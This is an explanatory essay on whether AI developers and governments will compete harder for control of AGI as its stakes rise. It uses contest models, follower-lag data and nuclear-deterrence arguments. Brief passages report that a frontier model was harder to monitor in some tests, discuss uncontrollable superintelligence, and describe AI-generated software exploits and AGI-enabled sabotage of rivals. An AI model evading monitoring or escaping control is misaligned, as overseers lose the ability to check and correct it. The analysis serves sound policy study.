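# Why AI Developers and States Compete Harder for Influence over AGI as Its Stakes Grow

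## What does it mean to seek influence over AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically or militarily important thinking tasks at least as well as people. Companies in the United States and elsewhere are trying to build it, and governments have started to intervene for their own strategic reasons. Influence over AGI is the power to affect who builds it, what it does, who may use it and who gains from it. Many people expect companies and states to compete harder for this influence as AI becomes more important to wealth, security and politics. That expectation rests on several separate claims about how companies and states behave, and some of them may be wrong.

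### What the terms mean and who the actors are

The definition above is close to the one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objects that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores models on ten equally weighted mental abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

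Some of the confusion about AGI comes from treating generality and level of intelligence as the same thing. Musser (2026) explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

Nobody can say for certain whether AGI already exists. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The head of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed, but the ARC Prize Foundation did not, even though Astra had scored very highly on its reasoning test. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". This disagreement matters less for a study of rivalry, because rivals need only believe that the next systems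 will be worth controlling. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that any AI able to give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, would be a plausible target for a race, whatever people call it.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. OpenAI defines it as systems that beat the smartest humans even when those humans have AI help, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that such systems might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs. They think superintelligence could follow AGI quickly, because AI that does research can help build better AI. Fears of lasting world dominance mostly concern superintelligence. AGI without it might amount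 to an extremely valuable product.

A developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models. California's 2025 bill on the safety of advanced AI defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). So far the developers are companies. In mid-2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom could find no national government publicly running a frontier project (*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, 2025).

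Treating a developer as one actor is a simplification, though. Founders may want personal control, while investors want returns and often hold voting shares. Staff can quit, blow the whistle or organise. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of four leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing down, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

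Governments also differ in how they can exert influence. A developer's home government can subsidise it or forbid it to release a product, while a foreign government can buy shares or close its own market to companies that ignore its laws. Armed forces want the technology for planning, drones and cyber operations, and they have leverage as large customers. Bostrom observes that the US government exerts a great deal of control over American weapons makers while owning almost none of them. Abraham and colleagues describe several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives.

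### Five routes to influence

The most direct way to influence AGI is to build it, because the builder chooses which products to make from it, who may buy them and on what terms. OpenAI's largest training run to date, for Astra, used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of AI's arithmetic, at a site in Texas.

Another way to seek influence over AGI is to own or govern the company building it. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) says that Musk, one of its co-founders, demanded majority equity, "absolute control" and the post of chief executive in its planned for-profit company in 2017. OpenAI is an interested party and published this account while Musk was suing it, but an email from the time of the negotiations supports the gist. In it, two other founders warned Musk that the proposed structure could end in "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according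 to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. OpenAI rejected Musk's terms.

An actor can also control the chips, energy and talent that builders need. Successive American administrations have used export controls to keep critical technology from strategic competitors. Chips are especially well suited to such controls because a large share of the most advanced ones come from one place, Taiwan.

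Organizations can also seek influence over AGI by shaping the rules for it, even if they don't train models. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, supported the California bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. To meet objections, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

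Last, an actor can slow a rival down. Musk left OpenAI's board and in 2023 launched a competitor, xAI (Miami Herald). In 2024 he sued OpenAI, asking the court to unwind its for-profit structure and order it to pay $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. He said OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a nonprofit. Whatever his motive, a win would have severely weakened a competitor. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case without ruling on the merits (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

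An actor who finds one route blocked may try another, as Musk did when he first sought to govern a developer, then built one, then went to court. A single measure can also combine several routes. An export ban on chips, for example, sets a rule, controls an input, and slows a rival. Anyone who tracks only spending on AI training will therefore miss much of the competition for influence.

### Players, payoffs and contests

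Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two bakeries want the contract to supply a town's schools, worth $10,000 in profit to the winner. Each can submit a plain bid, which costs $500 to prepare, or an elaborate one with samples and menus, which costs $2,500. If both submit the same kind of bid, each has an even chance of winning. An elaborate bid beats a plain one nine times in ten.

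The bakeries are the players, and a player's payoff is what it can expect to have after costs. If both submit plain bids, each expects $4,500, which is half of $10,000 minus the $500 cost. If one switches to an elaborate bid, it expects $6,500 and the other expects only $500. So both submit elaborate bids, and each expects $2,500. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, because a bakery that went back to a plain bid by itself would expect only $500. The bidding is also a contest, a rivalry in which each side spends to raise its chance of winning and cannot recover what it spent.

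Now shrink the contract to $4,000. The elaborate bid still costs an extra $2,000, and it still adds 40 percentage points to the chance of winning. But 40% of $4,000 is only $1,600, so both bakeries send plain bids. With these numbers the tipping point is $5,000. (Above it the bakeries are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. Scholars disagree about whether states face one over AGI.)

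The prize in a contest for influence over AGI is how much better off an actor is if it wins than if it loses. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries compete to reach AGI first. The winner receives a payoff A, and the other country receives B, the benefit of adopting AGI that someone else developed. The prize is A minus B, so it grows as much when losing gets worse as when winning gets better by the same amount.

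A baker who hurries a bid endangers nobody else, but AI developers who hurry may create a shared hazard, a risk of catastrophe for every actor. "Stakes" therefore includes both the prize and the losses from a bad outcome, which can give actors opposite incentives.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that higher stakes bring a harder struggle breaks down into five steps.

1. Control over AGI grows more valuable as AI becomes more important. This can be false even if AI itself becomes enormously valuable, because what counts is the gap between winning and losing. If rivals can copy or steal each advance within months, the loser ends up with nearly the same technology. Competition may also hand the gains to customers: Bostrom notes that with several AGI companies in the market, much of the potential profit may disappear. And a winner who cannot control the system has won very little,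 which is the danger that Rendall and colleagues most want policymakers to recognise.

2. Companies, investors and governments notice. They may not. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, so this premise could hold for AI companies and fail for states. Perception can also run ahead of the facts. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the causation runs partly from talk to money: stories of an AGI arms race justify aggressive investment despite doubts about whether and when AGI is feasible. If that is right, spending follows the story and could collapse along with it.

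3. They spend more when the prize is larger. This fails if extra money no longer buys a better chance of winning, for example because there are no more chips or power stations to be had. It can also fail if the danger grows as fast as the prize. Abraham and colleagues find that when the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of being first, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation between them becomes more stable. Bostrom thinks even great powers might consider slowing down unilaterally if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk to human survival.

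4. Stronger actors enter. An entrant is an actor that joins a contest already under way, and the obvious candidate is a national government. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The premise is false if powerful outsiders stay out, perhaps because they can get what they want by regulating developers, buying from them or owning shares in them. Bostrom's proposal for open global investment would encourage the last of these, though Bostrom concedes that the shareholdings on offer today are not enough to make America's rivals abandon their own efforts. A government may also simply not want to race. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

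5. Their entry intensifies the struggle. It might do the reverse. Weaker contestants may give up once a much stronger one arrives, or sell themselves to it. One version of Bostrom's scheme has a single company, with government favour and cheap capital, buying up its competitors. A state that joined in could also impose a speed limit on everyone within its borders.

The full conclusion follows only if all five hold, and they need not hold for every actor at the same time. For example, companies might outspend one another every year without any state joining them. A state might also enter the competition forcefully without its rivals wanting to respond.

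### Spending, risk-taking and coercion

If the struggle does intensify, that could mean that contestants spend more, take larger risks, or start to coerce one another. People who write about an AI race often don't distinguish between these. Abraham and colleagues give each country in their model a choice between a "baseline" strategy and an "accelerated" one, which is by definition both faster and less careful. That is reasonable in a simple model, but real developers can choose how fast to go and how careful to be separately.

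With Astra, for example, OpenAI spent more and, in that case, also waited. The model came out of OpenAI's largest training run, but the company slowed its release to add safety tests after concluding that its hacking ability might reach the company's "critical" threshold. OpenAI was not cautious in every respect, as Axios also reported its admission that Astra was harder to monitor in some tests. A developer short of money can do the opposite and skip tests, which lowers its spending but raises its risks.

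It also matters who bears the risk. A company that borrows heavily to build data centres risks mainly its investors' money, whereas one that releases a dangerous model too early risks everybody's safety. A large budget does not prove that a developer is racing, which means developing as fast as possible because a rival might arrive first. A company that buys chips to meet customer demand may spend just as much as one that is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say an actor races if it makes its decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI before others.

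Coercion means using threats, seizure or force to make others comply. It is mostly a tool of states. The US government can invoke the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies disclose what their technology can do and put government orders first. Export controls are a borderline case, because a government uses legal power over its own firms to deny technology to foreign ones.

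The most extreme way to seek influence over AGI is a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. A state might sabotage a rival's AI programme over the internet or bomb its data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they think either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were to let the other gain a decisive strategic advantage. An attacker would not need an AGI project of its own. A state that had fallen too far behind to win by spending could have the most reason to consider force.

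## How much would control over AGI be worth, and would it last?

The value of winning depends on what the winner can do with AGI that the losers can't, and on how long that advantage lasts. A lead that let one country disarm all the others would be worth almost any amount of money, while one that rivals closed in four months might be worth little more than four months of extra sales. Serious people disagree about which kind of lead AGI would give, and the evidence so far doesn't rule out either.

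### What different actors stand to win

Companies and their investors mostly want the extra profit they can make while nobody else sells anything as good. Governments collect some of that profit in tax, but officials who worry about an AGI race usually have military power in mind. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller lists four things that AGI's advocates expect it to give a state: military and cyber power that others cannot resist, defences that stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics.

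Political power at home gets less attention. Forethought, a research organisation, points out in *AGI and World Government* (2026) that someone must decide what the first AGI obeys, and that by default this will be the governing board of the project that built it. In a private company, the chief executive might outwit the board and effectively become a dictator. This power would go to individuals, so what a president would gain from AGI differs from what the United States would gain. A president who could replace doubtful soldiers and officials with loyal machines would gain enormously, while the country might be far worse off.

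Some actors mainly want to be safe from what a rival would do with AGI. Two of OpenAI's founders worried about Musk in this way, and governments worry about each other. An actor can be safe without winning. Unlike a state that wants to dominate, a state that only wants to avoid domination would be content if nobody came out far ahead.

Companies are also less likely than states to hold on to world dominance gained through AGI. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of AGI project to end up ruling others, because its home government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. Investors should therefore discount any forecast that a company will dominate the world.

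### The case for a decisive advantage

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Much of his argument depends on how fast AI improves. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to be making that transition at the same time, so even a modest lead could be enough to gain the advantage. If the transition takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together.

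The argument starts from the claim that AI speeds up AI research, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides some direct evidence for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, a single doubling would lead to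 an explosion only if each improvement sped up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.

The next claim is that a small lead widens. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on that index, or four months, which implies progress of about 2 points a month. If, hypothetically, the leader doubles its pace to 4 points a month and the follower stays at 2, the gap after a year is 32 points, and the follower has only reached a level that the leader passed eight months earlier. But if both double their pace, the gap stays at 8 points and the lag falls to two months. Whether the lead widens therefore depends largely on whether followers can use equally good AI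 for their own research. A leader can prevent that by keeping its best model in-house, but it then gives up the revenue from selling it.

The final claim is that the leader can turn superior AI into power over everyone else. Forethought suggests that the first project to reach superintelligence might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, or disarm other powers without bloodshed. It might also use sabotage, persuasion or force to keep them from building superintelligence. Supporters of this view sometimes cite the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with far better technology routed one of the world's largest armies in about 100 hours of ground fighting. They argue that if superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of a year or two could produce an equally one-sided war.

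Forethought's argument, which it published in an unfinished note, assumes that a project can make its AI do what it wants. It also assumes that progress is fast, continues for a long time, and happens mostly inside that one project, without help from outsiders such as chipmakers. Forethought thinks nobody knows whether these conditions will hold, and it considers it possible that competitors soon catch up and not much happens.

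### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in the same collection as Mueller that AGI would not end nuclear deterrence. He puts great weight on the fact that Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991.

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but the United States can't safely invade it and has failed to coerce it into giving up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conflicts before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side could usually win. He compares conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may outbid the side with the stronger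 military. Even spectacular economic growth from AGI would not change this.

To escape nuclear deterrence, the owner of AGI would need either a first strike that eliminated the other side's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, without a full test beforehand. The target could also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less plausible. A missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into the country, and Russia has been developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

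Fearon also objects that anyone free to credit AGI with any power that physics allows can always invent a threat that defeats the latest defence, such as an AGI that can detect every smuggled bomb. If AGI did bring such godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

The best reply to Fearon is that the leader may not need a disarming strike. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the others have no nuclear deterrent of their own. Against the nine, the leader could use means short of invasion, such as outgrowing them, winning over their allies and quietly sabotaging their AI projects. It's hard to believe that a government would risk the destruction of its own cities over any one of these. The Soviet Union lost its empire and then broke apart with its arsenal intact.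 Fearon's answer is that a nuclear state can meet any kind of coercion with nuclear risk if the matter is important enough to it. But a state in slow decline may never face a single loss large enough to justify that risk.

Fearon's argument is also weak on timing, because new submarines and hidden launchers take years to build, while the case for a decisive advantage rests on what a leader could do before others adjust. He accepts that AGI could weaken existing nuclear forces for a while, and that the scramble to restore them would be costly and dangerous. Even so, his argument is a good reason to expect a much smaller military advantage from AGI. It probably would not let a government conquer Russia or China.

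### Inventing AGI and putting it to use

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, gives a different reason to doubt that the first country to reach AGI would win much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing shift the balance of power mainly by spreading across a whole economy, and that where they were invented matters less. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically, which Ding attributes largely to the spread of machine tools and the training of many ordinary engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in important parts of the electronics industry, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because Americans used computers more widely.

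In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a compatible conclusion. They expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt those products, and expect adoption to be only as fast as organisations and laws can change. Factories also took decades to gain much from electricity, because owners had to rebuild them around many small motors in place of one big steam engine.

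Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia, and that neither country succeeded because it had invented the drone. Using even a brilliant drone swarm design in war still requires factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with each other.

AGI could, however, do much of the adopting itself. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, but AGI could, more or less by definition. METR's findings suggest that something like this has begun inside one AI company. But AI companies are about the easiest place for it to happen, since their staff know the technology better than anyone and do most of their work on computers. It will be harder in hospitals, shipyards and armies, and people who expect a decisive advantage probably disagree with those who don't mainly about how much harder.

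If Ding is right, a country can still gain a great deal from AGI, but it does so through training, infrastructure and sensible regulation, and can start after somebody else has built AGI. Mueller thinks China's leaders might choose such a "fast follower" strategy, letting the Americans build AGI first and counting on China to make better use of it. Espionage would then be a priority, and attacking American AI projects might be self-defeating.

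### How quickly do followers catch up?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first matched the scores of today's best open-weight models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight flagships were about two to six months behind at release. Epoch AI's average lags are similar, at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

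Comparisons between countries show a longer but variable lag. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap in performance instead, and put China's shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

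These figures probably make followers look closer than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag of open models at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Lags also differ by skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the top open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which matter more to armed forces than most benchmarks do. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

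The public record doesn't show the leaders pulling away. Epoch's average gap for open-weight models barely moved between October 2025 and May 2026, from 7 points to 8, and Kimi was only about three months behind in December. But if a leader were pulling away because it used its best models for its own research, the evidence would appear first in models that outsiders can't test, which makes it hard for them to tell whether leads are widening.

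The lag also depends partly on what the leaders allow. Some Chinese capability comes from American sources, including smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), so tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, prefer to ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Followers who copy can't easily overtake the leader, and they would fall further behind if the leader managed to stop the copying. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

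### What a short lead is worth

Suppose that being the only owner of an AI system is worth $5 billion a month more than owning it alongside competitors. If competitors need twelve months to match it, getting it first is worth $60 billion. Now suppose AI becomes four times as valuable, so that exclusive ownership is worth an extra $20 billion a month, but competitors need only three months to catch up. Getting it first is still worth $60 billion, so there is no more reason than before to fight over who does, even though AI has become much more important.

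In Abraham and colleagues' model, quick followers raise the loser's payoff and may also lower the winner's. The followers don't have to match the leader fully. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla judges that either kind of model is good enough for tasks of under eight hours. Only closed models can handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and Mozilla expects open models to do so four months later.

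But by the time competitors catch up, the leader has a newer model that nobody can match. The newsletter Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, and that the best closed models keep unlocking more valuable tasks, which leaves open models in "a state of perpetual catch-up". A company that stays three months ahead for ten years earns its premium for ten years. Staying ahead can therefore be worth a lot even when any single breakthrough is worth little, provided the company can afford to keep making breakthroughs.

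A short lead would also be worth much more if the leader could use it to gain a permanent advantage. If a state could disable every rival's AI programme during a three-month lead, that would be worth more than all the extra revenue the lead brought in. Even a small probability of gaining such a decisive advantage could dominate a government's calculations.

Fast followers don't help an actor who mainly wants safety, and may make things worse. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had produced working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped to users. A state that gets to AGI first will have to live with others that get it soon afterwards, including some it fears.

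### The prize that actors believe in

Companies and governments can only act on what they believe control over AGI is worth. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for war and peace than how fast it is coming or what it will do. Even if Fearon is entirely right about nuclear weapons, a frightened government might still attack a rival's data centres because it believes the rival is about to make the government's own missiles useless.

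Governments can disagree about how much the same lead matters. A Chinese leadership that thinks like Ding would be fairly relaxed about coming second. An American administration that believes in a decisive advantage would treat a lead of a few months as all-important, and would probably not believe that the Chinese were relaxed. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, because they are most likely to miscalculate then.

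Published measurements don't settle the matter, because officials can quote Epoch's seven months to reassure people or Raschka's 93 days to alarm them. Better information exists, but companies have good reasons to hide it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it. Rival governments have to guess from far less evidence than METR and Anthropic had.

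## How do a larger prize and stronger rivals change what each side spends?

The bakeries in the earlier example could only choose between a plain bid and an elaborate one, so a bigger contract didn't change their bids until it was worth more than $5,000. AI developers can set almost any budget. Economists usually study such rivalries with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980, which they have also applied to lobbying, lawsuits, patent races and wars. Each side's spending buys it chances of winning, as lottery tickets do. In this model, a larger prize always raises spending. A stronger rival can raise or lower it, depending on what makes that rival strong and how reliably spending more leads to winning.

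### The Tullock contest

In a Tullock contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A company that spends 30 when everyone together spends 100 has a 30% chance.

Suppose winning is worth $100 billion to each of two AI companies. If both spend $25 billion, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain is $50 billion before costs and $25 billion after. Neither can do better by changing only its own budget. If one company spent $35 billion instead, its chance would rise to 58%, but its expected gain after costs would fall to about $23 billion. If it spent $15 billion, that gain would be $22.5 billion.

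To get the general result, write V for the prize, x for a company's own spending and X for the total. The company expects Vx/X − x. One more dollar raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X², so it should keep spending until that extra chance is worth exactly a dollar, which means V(X − x)/X² = 1. If there are n equal rivals, X is n times x, and the condition becomes

x = V(n − 1)/n².

Together the rivals spend V(n − 1)/n, and each keeps V/n² on average. Sheremeta (2013) gives the same derivation in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* and notes that this equilibrium is the only one.

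Spending therefore rises in proportion to the prize. If V goes from 100 to 1,000, each of the two companies spends 250 instead of 25, but their chances of winning stay even. Both would be better off if they spent nothing and tossed a coin to decide the winner. The rest of the world might not benefit from that, since research spending can produce useful things even when its main purpose is to beat a rival.

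This analysis assumes that research gets no more expensive as a company does more of it, and that companies can't recover any of their spending. If the cost of research instead rises with the square of the amount, a prize ten times as large still raises spending tenfold, but companies get only about 3.2 times as much research. That may be closer to the truth in AI, where everyone wants the same chips. If a company could recover half its spending by renting out its data centres, it would spend 50 rather than 25 on a prize of 100.

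### A larger prize attracts more rivals

Now suppose anyone can join the first two companies by paying 5 for a research team and initial equipment. Newcomers will keep arriving as long as V/n², the amount each contestant keeps, is at least 5.

With a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 5, four companies enter. Each spends 18.75, for a total of 75, and keeps 6.25 before the entry cost. A fifth company would reduce that to 4, which is less than the cost of entering. With a prize of 1,000, 14 companies enter and spend about 66 each, or 929 in total. Their entry costs add another 70, so they spend almost the entire prize.

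Entry thus makes total spending more sensitive to the prize. The total rises more than twelvefold while each company's budget rises only three and a half times, so anyone who watched a single company would badly underestimate how much competition had grown.

In AI, though, the cost of entry has probably risen along with the prize. To match OpenAI's largest training run, a newcomer would need more than 100,000 GPUs. If the entry cost in the example also rose tenfold, to 50, a prize of 1,000 would attract only four companies, which would together spend 750.

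In these examples, each company spends less as more companies compete. But in the model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, companies also share a risk of catastrophe, and more rivals can make each one race harder.

Companies may also misjudge their own chances. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study contestants who overestimate how much their own spending achieves, and find that overconfidence always leads more of them to enter. If every company in the example believes its money works twice as well as it does, a prize of 1,000 attracts 27 companies instead of 14, and together they spend about 1,790. With only two companies, however, overconfidence lowers spending, from 25 each to about 22 when the prize is 100. A company that thinks it is comfortably ahead of its only rival sees less reason to spend. In a crowded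 field, it still thinks it is likely to lose, so overestimating what its money achieves makes spending look more worthwhile.

### What happens when a state joins

A government that cares about military power as well as profit may value winning far more than a company does. When rivals value the prize differently, each of them still spends until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of extra chance. If Vi is what winning is worth to rival i, then

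X = (n − 1) / (the sum of 1/Vi) and xi = X(1 − X/Vi).

Stein (2002) worked out the equilibrium for this case in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants*. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study of online work platforms, gives a compact form of the rule that determines exactly who drops out.

If a state that values winning at 400 joins the two original companies, the sum of 1/Vi is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0025, or 0.0225. Dividing 2 by that sum gives total spending of about 89, up from 50. The state spends about 69 of this. Each company cuts its budget from 25 to about 10, and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 11%. If the third contestant were instead another company like the first two, total spending would rise only to 67, and each company would spend about 22.

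The companies cut back because their money now buys less. When the others are already spending X, the first dollar from a small contestant buys a chance of winning of roughly 1/X. Once X passes 100, that chance is worth less than a dollar to a contestant who values winning at 100, so it should spend nothing. Two states that each value winning at 400 would quadruple total spending to 200, and both companies would quit.

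The entry of a single state can't push total spending above 100 in this example, however much that state values winning, because the companies give up as spending approaches that level and leave the state with nobody to outspend. Exceeding 100 takes two strong rivals, so total spending depends heavily on the second-strongest contestant. If this is right, a national AGI project in the United States would drive up spending much more when facing a comparable project in China than when facing only companies.

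Matros (2006), in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*, proved that adding a contestant always increases the share of the prize that rivals use up in competing for it, and always lowers each existing contestant's chance of winning. In response, favourites tend to spend more and underdogs less. In the example, the state spends 64 and the company 16 when they are the only contestants. When the second company joins, the state raises its spending to 69 and the first company cuts its spending to 10.

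Fixed costs can change this result. With the state in the contest, each company keeps only about 1.2 on average, so a company that must pay 5 to keep its research team together would do better to leave. If one leaves, the other keeps 4, which is still less than 5, so it leaves too. The state then has no reason to spend anything on beating rivals, though it would still have to pay for building AGI, which Tullock's model leaves out. The state's entry could therefore raise spending from 50 to 89 or eliminate most of it, depending on whether the companies have already paid their fixed costs.

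### Wanting the prize more, or being better at winning it

The state in the example is strong because it wants the prize more. A rival can also be strong because it gets more out of each dollar, for instance through better researchers or AI that speeds up its research.

Suppose the newcomer is a company that values winning at 100, like the others, but gets four times the effect from the same spending. The original companies face as much competition as they did from the state, so they again cut back to about 10 each. The newcomer needs to spend only about 17 to match the effect of the state's 69, so total spending falls from 50 to 37.

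| Who competes | Each original company spends | Each newcomer spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies that value winning at 100 | 25 | – | 50 |
| The same, plus a third identical company | 22 | 22 | 67 |
| The same two, plus a state that values winning at 400 | 10 | 69 | 89 |
| The same two, plus two such states | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| The same two, plus a company whose money goes four times as far | 10 | 17 | 37 |

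Economists call this the discouragement effect. Weaker contestants cut back when they face a stronger one, and total effort falls as the gap widens. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that laboratory studies of Tullock contests and several other kinds support it well. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) illustrates it with two contestants who want the prize equally but differ in ability. Both reduce their effort as the gap grows, the weaker because it is likely to lose and the stronger because it can win with less. If one company's money is four times as effective as the other's, each spends 16 instead of 25. The paper also suggests that stronger contestants may keep up their effort in practice because they fail to foresee that weaker ones will cut back.

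For AGI, the two kinds of strength could have opposite effects on spending. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that a developer can become more productive by using its own AI, and if only one developer managed this, its rivals might spend less. A government that joined because it feared for its security would have a larger Vi, and total spending would rise, at least if the companies stayed in the contest. The claim that stronger rivals intensify the struggle is therefore much more plausible for entrants that care more about the prize than for entrants that are only more productive.

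### When the biggest spender always wins

In a Tullock contest, luck helps decide the winner, so a company that outspends its only rival two to one still loses a third of the time. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder is certain to win, and everyone pays their bid, including the losers.

No fixed pair of budgets is stable under that rule, because a company could always beat its rival by spending slightly more. In equilibrium, each company chooses its budget at random between 0 and 100. On average they spend a total of 100, which is the whole prize and twice what they would spend in a Tullock contest.

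If the state joins, it could guarantee victory by spending just over 100, and the companies know it. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) gives a formula for expected total spending when the two strongest bidders value the prize at v1 and v2, which is (v1 + v2)v2/(2v1). With the state's value at 400 and a company's at 100, the total is 62.5, so the much stronger entrant reduces spending by more than a third. The state spends 50 on average. One company spends nothing three-quarters of the time and 12.5 on average, while the other stays out.

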